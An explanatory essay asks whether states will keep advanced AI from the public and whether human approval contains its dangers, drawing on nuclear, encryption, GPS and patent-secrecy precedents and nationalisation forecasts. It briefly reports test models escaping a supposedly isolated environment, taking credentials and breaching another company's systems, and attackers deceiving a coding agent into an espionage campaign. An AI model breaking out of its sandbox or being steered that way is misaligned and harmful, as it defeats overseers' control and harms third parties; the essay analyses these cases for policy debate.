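# Will Governments Keep Advanced AI from the Public, and Will Humans Keep the Final Decision?

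## What are the two claims, and what do their terms mean?

Companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) that writes software, helps with research and operates computers with little supervision. Some of these abilities would also help someone trying to break into a hospital's network or plan an attack. Many people who accept that such systems can be dangerous still expect the danger to stay contained, usually for one of two reasons. The first claim is that the military or the government will keep the most capable systems from the public. The second is that a human will make the final decision before a system's output takes effect. The main reply to both claims is that competition between firms and between states weakens these safeguards.

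### The two arguments

The claim about governments, the state-control argument, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that can do great harm is a strategic asset: it gives its holder power over rivals.
2. States keep strategic assets in their own hands.
3. So the public will not get dangerous AI.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) treats the second premise as close to a law of history. On this view, governments end up with authority over every technology that shifts power between states, and AI is going the same way. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz fear that outcome. They say Biden White House officials told them that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do so again. Fortune (2024) carried their account, for which they are the only source.

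This argument fits AI awkwardly because private companies develop AI with little state involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that this departs from the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. A government that wants advanced AI for itself has to take over or restrict something that companies already sell. The second premise also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because a state can hold an asset without denying it to anyone else. Grogan thinks downloadable models suit a government best, since no vendor can cut off a copy on the government's own machines, but then everybody else can have a copy too. The conclusion follows only if "keep" means "exclude others", which is much harder to do.

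The claim about human decisions, the final-decision argument, looks like this:

1. A machine does harm only when some action takes effect in the world.
2. A person approves every such action before it takes effect.
3. So a person can prevent the harm.

The word "can" matters because the argument establishes only that the person has an opportunity to say no. Whether they have the time, information and will to use it is a separate, empirical question.

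Competition threatens the second premise of each argument. A company that holds a model back may lose customers to a rival that does not, and a government that restrains its own companies cannot stop foreign ones from releasing their models. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists ways governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to: the necessary hardware spreads, algorithms keep improving, or somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. He adds that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return has come.

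Human approval takes time, which is a different weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that senior US defence officials have said the United States may have to develop weapons that attack without an operator's intervention if its competitors do.

Concern about rivals can lead to opposite conclusions about how tightly a state should control AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes one camp that wants no requirements on AI companies, for fear of letting China win, and another that wants a single government-led project with a worldwide monopoly.

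### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that it can do many kinds of tasks, such as translating a letter or finding a fault in a program. The model is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, which is a number that represents its strength. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs.

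According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The finished model is a set of numbers. Copying them costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

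Most people use a model without having its weights, either through a website or through software that sends requests to the developer's servers. The developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests, repair a flaw for every user at once, or close an account.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Researchers can examine the model, a hospital can use it without sending patient data to an outside company, and speakers of a minority language can adapt it. But users can also remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. If someone stole a closed model's weights, its developer would lose control of it in much the same way, though Bengio and colleagues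 knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

"The public will not get it" could mean that people cannot use a model at all, or only that they cannot possess it. One arrangement in between is trusted-partner access, in which a developer releases a model to chosen organisations before the public, or instead of the public.

A developer can also use a model without releasing it to anyone. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as a provider making a model it has developed available for use within its own organization. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own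 AI research, with limited outside oversight.

This complicates the state-control argument, which includes only two parties, the state and the public. A private company may have a model that the public cannot access, and the government may know little about what the company does with it.

### The levers a state has

A government that wants to decide who gets a model has several tools:

- Ownership: the state builds the model itself, takes over a developer or buys a stake in one.
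- Secrecy: the state classifies the research or the weights and punishes disclosure.
- Export control: the state forbids a company to supply foreigners without permission.
- Licensing: the state requires a permit before a company may train, release or sell a model.
- Purchasing: the state gives contracts to companies that accept its terms and shuts out those that refuse.

These measures affect different people. Export control doesn't formally restrict a country's own citizens, but it can affect them in practice. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that when a US export order arrived in June 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it switched off two models for everyone. Purchasing binds only companies that want the government's business, though that can be a strong incentive. *Gatekeeping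 the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that early government access to a model can give its developer an advantage in winning contracts. It also reports that President Trump and other officials favour government stakes in AI companies, after a deal for 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

None of the five retrieves weights that people have already downloaded, so a state that wants to keep a model from the public has to act before release.

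### In, on and out of the loop

The terms used in the final-decision argument come from engineering. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 study for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) set out three categories of weapons, and the US military's directive on autonomous weapons has close equivalents.

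Suppose that a drone is circling over a road and its software marks a truck as a rocket launcher.

With a human in the loop, the operator studies the video, decides that the truck is a proper target and orders the missile. If she does nothing, the drone doesn't fire. The armed drones of the early 2010s worked this way, according to *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic.

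With a human on the loop, the software picks the truck and begins the attack. The operator watches, and the attack goes ahead unless she calls it off.

With the human out of the loop, the operator's part ends when she sends the drone to search that stretch of road for launchers. The drone finds the truck and fires on it without anyone looking at it first.

In practice, the first two cases differ when the person is slow, distracted or unsure. Only the first meets the argument's second premise as it stands. A weaker premise, requiring only that a person can refuse each action, would also cover the second case if the operator has time to react. Some commanders prefer the second case because it is faster. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the command responsible for North American air defence, telling a Senate hearing in 2020 that the military had to move from "in"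 to "on" the loop so that it could decide "at the speed of relevance".

Which label applies depends on where someone decides the loop begins and ends. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, since he steers and turns the system on and off. If the process is managing speed and distance, he is on the loop, since he is watching the system do it. An official could similarly call the last version of the drone strike human-in-the-loop, on the grounds that a person ordered the mission.

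In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase because it reassures people without specifying what the human does. They prefer to ask whether the machine waits for an instruction to act or acts unless someone stops it, which is a better test than the label.

### Four combinations

Keeping a model from the public and requiring a person to approve its actions are separate choices. All four combinations already exist, at least in civilian use.

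Anthropic has restricted one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users because of its skill at hacking. The company uses an early version of it, along with other Claude models, to look for security flaws in open-source software, and people review the findings before they go to the software's maintainers. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects this way. The model is withheld from the public and its work needs human approval, but only for findings that are sent to maintainers. Most of the bugs it found have had no human check, according to *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, an article from the security news site Help Net Security.

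A system withheld from the public can also act without a person's approval. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its most capable models had escaped what it believed was an isolated test environment. The company had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. The public had no access to the test set-up, and the models did not need anyone's approval to reach Hugging Face. A government could likewise run a secret model without requiring a person to approve its actions.

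Among public models, Claude Code, a commercial agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer, provides both examples. A user can have it ask before it acts, or let it work alone in "auto mode", where a second piece of software screens its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026, while enterprise customers would still have to opt in. Experienced users in an earlier Anthropic study, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, had already moved from being in the loop to being on it. They let the agent work for long stretches without approving each step, but interrupted it more often during complex tasks.

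Because the choices are separate, evidence against one claim does not refute the other. For example, someone who expects every model to leak can still trust human approval.

### Three dangers

Both claims promise to contain dangerous AI, and "dangerous" covers at least three different problems.

One is misuse by members of the public, such as criminals or terrorists. Here state control, if it worked, would help directly. Human approval would help very little, because the person giving the approval is the one who means harm. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign from 2025 in which attackers deceived Anthropic's coding agent into thinking that it was doing defensive security testing, then left an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work to it, against roughly thirty organisations. People did step in at a few decision points. They were the attackers. (They also worked for a state,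 by Anthropic's account a Chinese-sponsored group, so even this case does not fit neatly under "the public".)

Another danger is error or abuse by the state. Keeping AI from the public does not reduce this danger and could increase it, since the most capable systems stay with the institution that already has the police and the army. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of states concentrating power through AI surveillance and automated governance. A human decision is more useful here, but mainly against error, because an operator may notice that a target identified as a truck is a school bus. It helps against abuse only if the operator is willing to disobey.

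The third is a system that escapes human control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think this description focuses too much on the machine. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose some of it to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, a system that would outperform humans at nearly everything.

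On either definition, withholding a model offers only partial protection. It limits how many copies are running and who can tamper with them, but an escape could begin inside the developer's own test environment. A mild version of this happened at OpenAI in July. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the press's description of models "gone rogue" and blame the people who switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. That seems right, but it is not very comforting, since those people believed the environment was sealed. Human approval is similarly limited, because it can stop a system only if the system cannot act without it and the person understands what they are approving.

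## When have states kept a technology from the public before?

The state-control argument depends on the historical claim that states keep control of strategic assets. The American record is the easiest to check. The US government has kept nuclear weapons from the public for eighty years. It tried to restrict strong encryption but failed. It deliberately gave civilians a less accurate satellite navigation signal, but later ended the practice. It currently keeps several thousand patent applications secret.

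### Nuclear weapons

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before the government asked them to. In 1940 scientists in the United States withheld several papers on nuclear fission, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had wrongly concluded from their own measurements that it would not, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

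After the Second World War, Congress put atomic energy under government control. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, title to all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Only the Commission could legally own plants able to make enough of this material for a bomb. The Act also barred patents on inventions useful only for making bombs or bomb material.

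Congress then created a category of information called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what the Commission cleared for publication. Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official decides that it should, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists. Lawyers call this "born classified". The rule also covers private work. Quist points out that someone without a clearance could produce restricted data and then not be allowed to possess it.

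The first draft of the bill left basic science free and restricted only technical information, but legislators could not find a workable way to separate the two.

For decades the Atomic Energy Commission mostly relied on voluntary cooperation to restrict private nuclear research and publishing. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges. According to Quist, the government has gone to court against an unwilling private party only once.

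In 1979, the US government tried to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The press lawyer James Goodale wrote in *"Born Classified"* (1979) that the government's case was new because it did not require showing that anyone had classified Morland's information or leaked it to him. The information only had to meet the definition of restricted data, and the publisher had to have reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help another country.

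In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) granted an injunction against publishing the article. He conceded that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", since the work takes heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. The magazine's side argued that other countries would eventually develop the bomb anyway. Warren answered that a delay can matter a great deal when the weapon is this destructive.

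The ban on *The Progressive*'s H-bomb article lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government abandoned the case after other newspapers published the secret, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ever decided whether the Constitution allows the government to censor ideas that a private person worked out alone.

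A judge was willing to use the government's power to keep the secret, but that power stopped working once several people could piece the secret together. Even so, no one built a private hydrogen bomb. The lack of plutonium and enriched uranium kept the bomb from the public much more than the lack of an explanation did. Secrecy also failed to keep the bomb from other states. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and five countries had hydrogen bombs by the time of Warren's ruling.

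Congress loosened even the nuclear secrecy rules in 1954, because power companies wanted reactors. It rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to let officials release data that posed no "undue risk", an easier test than the old one. But officials still use the Act to restrict information. In 2001, for example, the Secretary of Energy declared privately produced information on a laser enrichment process to be restricted data.

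### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which a group of ordinary computers could search in the 1990s. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

During the Cold War the United States listed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home but needed a State Department licence to export it. These controls worked fairly well while the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, and a few contractors did most of the serious work on encryption and hardly anyone else wanted it.

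Academics ended that arrangement. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later, three MIT researchers used the same principle to devise RSA, a practical system for encrypting and signing messages. An NSA employee warned the engineers' professional society in a letter that publishing such work might break the arms export rules. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted it within months after protests.

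US export rules on encryption became harder to defend as computers spread. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's printed textbook *Applied Cryptography* but refused a licence for a disk containing the same source code.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it, including online. Officials told him that it was a munition and needed a licence, so he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel accepted that source code is a form of speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. She ruled that requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, and that the licensing scheme lacked the safeguards the Constitution demands. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999.

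This case did less to end the export rules than people often claim. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, much as it had backed down in *The Progressive* before a higher court could settle the question. The suit ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the issue.

Commercial pressure probably did more. Netscape, the leading browser company, had to ship a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. Customers abroad could buy strong encryption from other suppliers. By June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

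The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules, and companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the police to recover keys. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let them export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, except to a few embargoed countries. Anyone could also post freely available source code online after notifying the government.

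### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a better test of state power, because the US military built and ran the satellites. During the 1990s the military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability. The civilian signal was accurate to about 100 metres and the encrypted military signal to within 20 metres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*. The Pentagon turned the errors off during the Gulf War because its own troops were using commercial receivers.

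Engineers soon found a way around the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal. They put a receiver at a spot whose exact position they already knew. The difference between that position and the one the satellites gave was the error, which they could broadcast as a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard was building a network to broadcast these corrections while another part of the government was adding the errors. Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, did not degrade its civilian signal. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a National Research Council report, noted this and recommended turning the US errors off immediately.

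Foreign customers also mattered. RAND, a think tank with close military ties, warned that users from Japan to Europe were considering rival systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*. RAND was nonetheless cautious about ending the degradation. In 1996 Clinton announced that the degradation would stop within a decade, to give the armed forces time to prepare, according to the policy, which SpaceNews reproduced.

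Ending the deliberate errors in the public GPS signal took four years. When they stopped in May 2000, GPS had more than four million users and an $8 billion market that officials expected to double in three years, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000). The military kept its encrypted signal and developed ways to deny GPS to an enemy in one region without affecting users elsewhere. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add the errors, according to its page on *Selective Availability*.

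The U.S. government owned every GPS satellite and could have kept adding errors to the civilian signal indefinitely. It stopped because the policy cost a great deal and no longer kept much from enemies.

### Secret patents

The US patent office issued more than 11,000 wartime secrecy orders between 1940 and 1945, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended the power to suppress inventions into peacetime, as Nestor (2026) describes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. Under the Act, the government can suppress an invention that it neither owns nor paid for.

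Patent office staff screen applications and refer sensitive ones to a defence agency. If the agency's head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order. The office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not disclose the invention. An order lasts a year, but the office can keep renewing it as long as an agency asks.

The number of invention secrecy orders is growing. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives patent office figures of 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The office imposed 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020. The patent attorney Steve Hansen gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025 in a video, *Your patent sucks* (2026).

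The power is narrower than those totals suggest, because most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. By Nestor's calculation, private inventors received an average of about 15 a year over five years, and Aftergood's figures show none in fiscal 2024. Of that year's 356 new orders, 145 were of the mildest type. According to the patent office notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (USPTO, 2025), this type is meant to allow the widest possible use of the information while preventing unlawful exports.

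The Act would cover very little AI, because a secrecy order applies to a patent application, and a developer that protects its weights as a trade secret never files one. Nestor argues that the power to issue these orders has also weakened since 2013, when changes to patent law gave inventors more room to publish before they file.

### When secrecy held

Five conditions help explain these outcomes. When a technology needs a scarce physical input, the state can guard that input even after the idea has spread. When the state funds the work, officials can write secrecy into the contract before it begins. With few producers, a few requests may be enough, as with the four centrifuge companies. Where civilian demand is low, nobody loses much money from the restriction or lobbies against it. Finally, a ban achieves little if people can get the same thing from a foreign supplier.

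| Case | Scarce physical input | State funding | Few producers | Little civilian demand | No foreign supplier | Did the public get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for bombs, no for power | Mostly: other states built bombs but did not sell them to the public | No |
| Strong encryption | No | Mostly, until the 1970s | Until the 1970s | No, by the 1990s | No | Yes |
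| Accurate civilian GPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2000 |
| Inventions under secrecy orders | Varies | Mostly | Mostly | Probably | Unknown | Apparently not |
| Frontier AI | Yes for training, no for copying | Mostly private | Yes | No | No | Yes, with some models withheld |

The best argument for state control of AI is that training a leading model takes data centres full of chips, which are hard to hide and which few companies can afford. Officials can therefore identify the companies they would need to control.

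But chips limit the spread of AI less than plutonium limits the spread of bombs, because a trained model can be copied without training it again, whereas every new bomb needs more plutonium. Running the copy still takes chips, which limits how many people can use a very large model at scale, but this would not stop a criminal group that can rent servers.

On the other conditions, AI looks more like encryption in the 1990s. Private investors paid for the data centres, and companies own them. Proposals for an "AI Manhattan Project" would change that, but in 1946 Congress took over a nuclear programme that the government had already built. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so demand is far greater than it was for GPS in 2000. Chinese developers also publish the weights of capable models, though how much that matters depends on how quickly they can match a model that an American company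 withholds.

If these cases support any kind of control over AI, it is probably the kind used for GPS, where the government and its partners get the full version and the public gets a weaker one for some years. This could be worthwhile for the reason Warren gave about time, but it would achieve much less than supporters of state control promise, because the public would still get the dangerous version later.

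### What the precedents cannot settle

Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matters most. Nuclear weapons are the clearest success and meet nearly all five conditions, so any one of them could be the main reason for it. It is also easy to pick conditions that fit when the outcomes are already known. All four cases are American, and a government that faces no independent courts or free press might have kept encryption secret for longer.

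The historical record is also biased toward failed secrecy, because successful secrecy often leaves no public trace. Between 1970 and 1974, three employees of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, the method that Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group later made famous. GCHQ did not acknowledge this until 1997. If the academics had worked on something else, historians might not know about GCHQ's work. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists points out that outsiders do not know the actual scope of secrecy orders, because the US government has not released its current criteria for them.

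The record therefore probably understates how well states can keep technologies secret. It is less clear how much this supports the state-control argument, because the missing cases are mostly technologies the public has never heard of, while people already use AI at work.

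## Will governments take over the leading AI projects?

Some people expect the US government to take over the leading AI companies because they cannot imagine it leaving artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a few firms in California. AGI usually means AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of this kind in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

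1. AI improves in large jumps. By 2025 or 2026 it outdoes people with doctorates at raw problem-solving, and by 2027 or 2028 it starts to automate software engineering widely.
2. Something frightens officials. A model might help novices make biological weapons or hack critical systems by itself, or the government might discover that Chinese spies have got into the American labs.
3. Officials conclude that superintelligence will be a decisive military technology. Around 2026 or 2027, Washington begins to ask whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
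4. They also conclude that private companies cannot handle it.
5. Congress spends trillions on chips and power, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that private companies cannot cope, for which Aschenbrenner gives several reasons. He thinks that if Chinese intelligence made stealing a model's weights its top priority, no company could stop it without help from American intelligence, including strict vetting of staff and guards on the data centres. A chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, so Aschenbrenner wants superintelligence under a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. Competing companies may also rush through the most dangerous stage, when somebody has to decide whether to delay a training run by three months on ambiguous evidence.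 Finally, he argues that only a government can enforce limits on other countries' projects.

He expects the change to be sudden. In early 2020 American politicians were still playing down Covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project also began slowly. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the full-scale effort started only in December 1941. These comparisons are fair, but a forecast of sudden change is hard to check early, since years of official inactivity would fit it too.

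"Takeover" may also be too strong a word for what Aschenbrenner has in mind. He thinks the arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. Once the worst danger has passed, he expects companies to sell civilian versions, much as Boeing went from bombers to the 707 airliner. He also expects open models to continue, a couple of years behind the leaders. So in the most prominent forecast of a government project, the public gets advanced AI after a delay, while the government keeps the military uses to itself.

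### A Manhattan Project by contract

The idea gained official support in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. All twelve commissioners approved the report.

The Commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign large multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. It was less clear about its target, AGI. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is much higher, and a programme might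 meet the first years earlier.

Despite the name, neither measure would take a lab out of private hands or limit what the public can use. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had largely left the details to the executive branch.

### Influence without ownership

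*Soft Nationalization*, an essay responding to Aschenbrenner, argues that the US government will gain control over AI companies gradually and will treat full ownership as a last resort. Buying the companies would be very expensive. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was worth $3 trillion when the essay came out. Google and Meta have built their AI labs into the rest of their businesses, so removing the labs would disrupt the companies' plans and start long legal fights. American officials also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. Most importantly, officials can probably get what they want by milder means.

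The essay lists thirteen sets of measures that a government could tighten over time, including these:

| Area | Mild | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Data on usage and incidents | Inspections and early access to models | Officials permanently inside the labs |
| Management | Government advisers | A joint public-private committee | Control of the board or choice of executives |
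| Development | Reports on large training runs | Approval or licences for training | A ban above a certain size |
| Customers | A list of major customers | Approval of large contracts | A state agency as sole distributor |
| Joint work | One-off contracts | Research partnerships | Labs merged into a federal agency |

Some of the strongest measures amount to nationalisation, even if they aren't called that, and Aschenbrenner's joint venture would fit somewhere in the bottom row. This narrows the disagreement to whether the government will merge rival labs into a single effort or supervise them separately. The gradual version is probably the safer prediction, but partly because almost anything a government does would count as evidence for it.

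"Soft" nationalisation can also refer specifically to equity stakes or partnerships that share AI's wealth, as it does in R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. The think tank opposes these along with outright ownership, because both rest on the idea that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

Militarily vital technologies don't always end up in secret state projects. Every tank factory needs electricity, yet Britain and France nationalised their electricity industries in the 1940s to run them as public utilities, and nobody tried to keep the technology from the public. A government can leave most of a supply chain open and guard only the last few steps, such as the design of a stealth bomber. If AI is a general input like electricity, an army can buy the same models as everyone else and keep secret only its own data and the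 systems it builds around them.

The comparison with electricity is stronger the more work it takes to turn a model into a weapon. It fits well if the model needs the army's own maps and sensor data, but much less well if the model can find and exploit software flaws by itself, because a thief who copies that model's weights already has most of the weapon.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue for a large national AI programme without the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They would base the programme on Apollo, which cost about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, 0.4% a year, or $100 billion a year today. But Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology spread into industry. They think the country that applies AI most widely will gain more than the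 one that invents it, and that a secret military project would turn the public against AI. They would still protect the most expensive models from theft. They also hope a peaceful programme would provoke China less, though Apollo was itself part of a race against the Soviet Union.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends private ownership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more regulated companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy shares. Even rivals such as China could invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Powerful people would have a financial reason to defend the companies' independence, and foreign governments would have a little less reason to race or to sabotage them. The host government could still block a dangerous product or halt development.

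Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than an American national project. His rough comparison uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared AGI equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He puts the figure for global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. But the comparison works better for money than for power, because in Bostrom's own example some shares carry a thousand votes each, and the company could allocate them to its founders.

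A government could also keep AI from the public without nationalising the companies that make it. Bostrom thinks the US government might restrict sales of the most capable AI even to its own citizens. It already has a great deal of control over private weapons makers, because it is their main customer, decides who gets security clearances and stations its staff in their factories.

### The forecast against events

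Aschenbrenner's deadline had not arrived by December 2026, but some of the steps he described had already happened. Models could find previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI's test models had broken into another company's live systems. The US government had used export controls to restrict some models. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic in early 2026 had also led people outside specialist circles to discuss nationalisation. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remained separate companies that sold competing models to the public.

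The Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025, comes closest to a government project. In the executive order creating it, the administration compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Energy Department runs it and plans to combine the resources of seventeen national laboratories, including supercomputers and scientific data, in a single AI platform for research. But Benson Pham points out in *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay for the Alexander Hamilton Society, that Genesis has no mechanism for drawing on private companies' ability to build at scale.

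Pham would add an industry-led consortium and cites precedents from earlier emergencies. During the Second World War, the government paid for factories and let companies run them. In the 1980s, when Japanese chipmakers were overtaking American ones, fourteen US firms and the Pentagon split the cost of a research consortium called SEMATECH, and the firms set its agenda. These cases count against the assumption that a national emergency leads to state ownership.

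The government could also compel companies to cooperate. Bostrom explains that the Defense Production Act lets it make companies disclose their capabilities and prioritize its orders, in extreme cases at controlled prices. The DX rating that the Commission wanted is part of this priority system. Using the Act this way would give the government first call on a company's chips or models without taking ownership. The public might still notice, because a company short of chips would have less capacity left for other customers.

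The Washington Examiner reported that in October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the security agencies would start taking AI seriously, though a task force is still far from a merged national laboratory.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, is the best evidence about whether the government or the public had the better AI. It gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. The stated aim is to close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff can use. Faster purchasing would close that gap only if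 the public was ahead, so some national security staff had worse AI at work than the public could get with a paid subscription.

AI companies sold their models to the public while government buyers were still working through procurement rules. The state-control argument assumes the reverse, as happened with GPS, where the armed forces had the better version.

The clause is limited evidence. It concerns the national security workforce in general, so a few specialised units may have had better tools. It also describes a problem with buying AI, which a government can fix much faster than an inability to build it. If the agencies catch up and developers give them early access to new models, the gap could reverse.

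However, the White House memorandum directs the agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to customise it or build their own where commercial products are unsuitable. It does not order them to replace the companies. It also calls for a plan for secure government computing facilities, and relies on partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the leading models from theft. So far, this looks much more like the gradual model than a single national project.

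### Would a state monopoly be safer?

A government might still merge the labs after a serious attack or a theft of weights. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the labs would probably be bad on balance, but that nobody should be confident either way.

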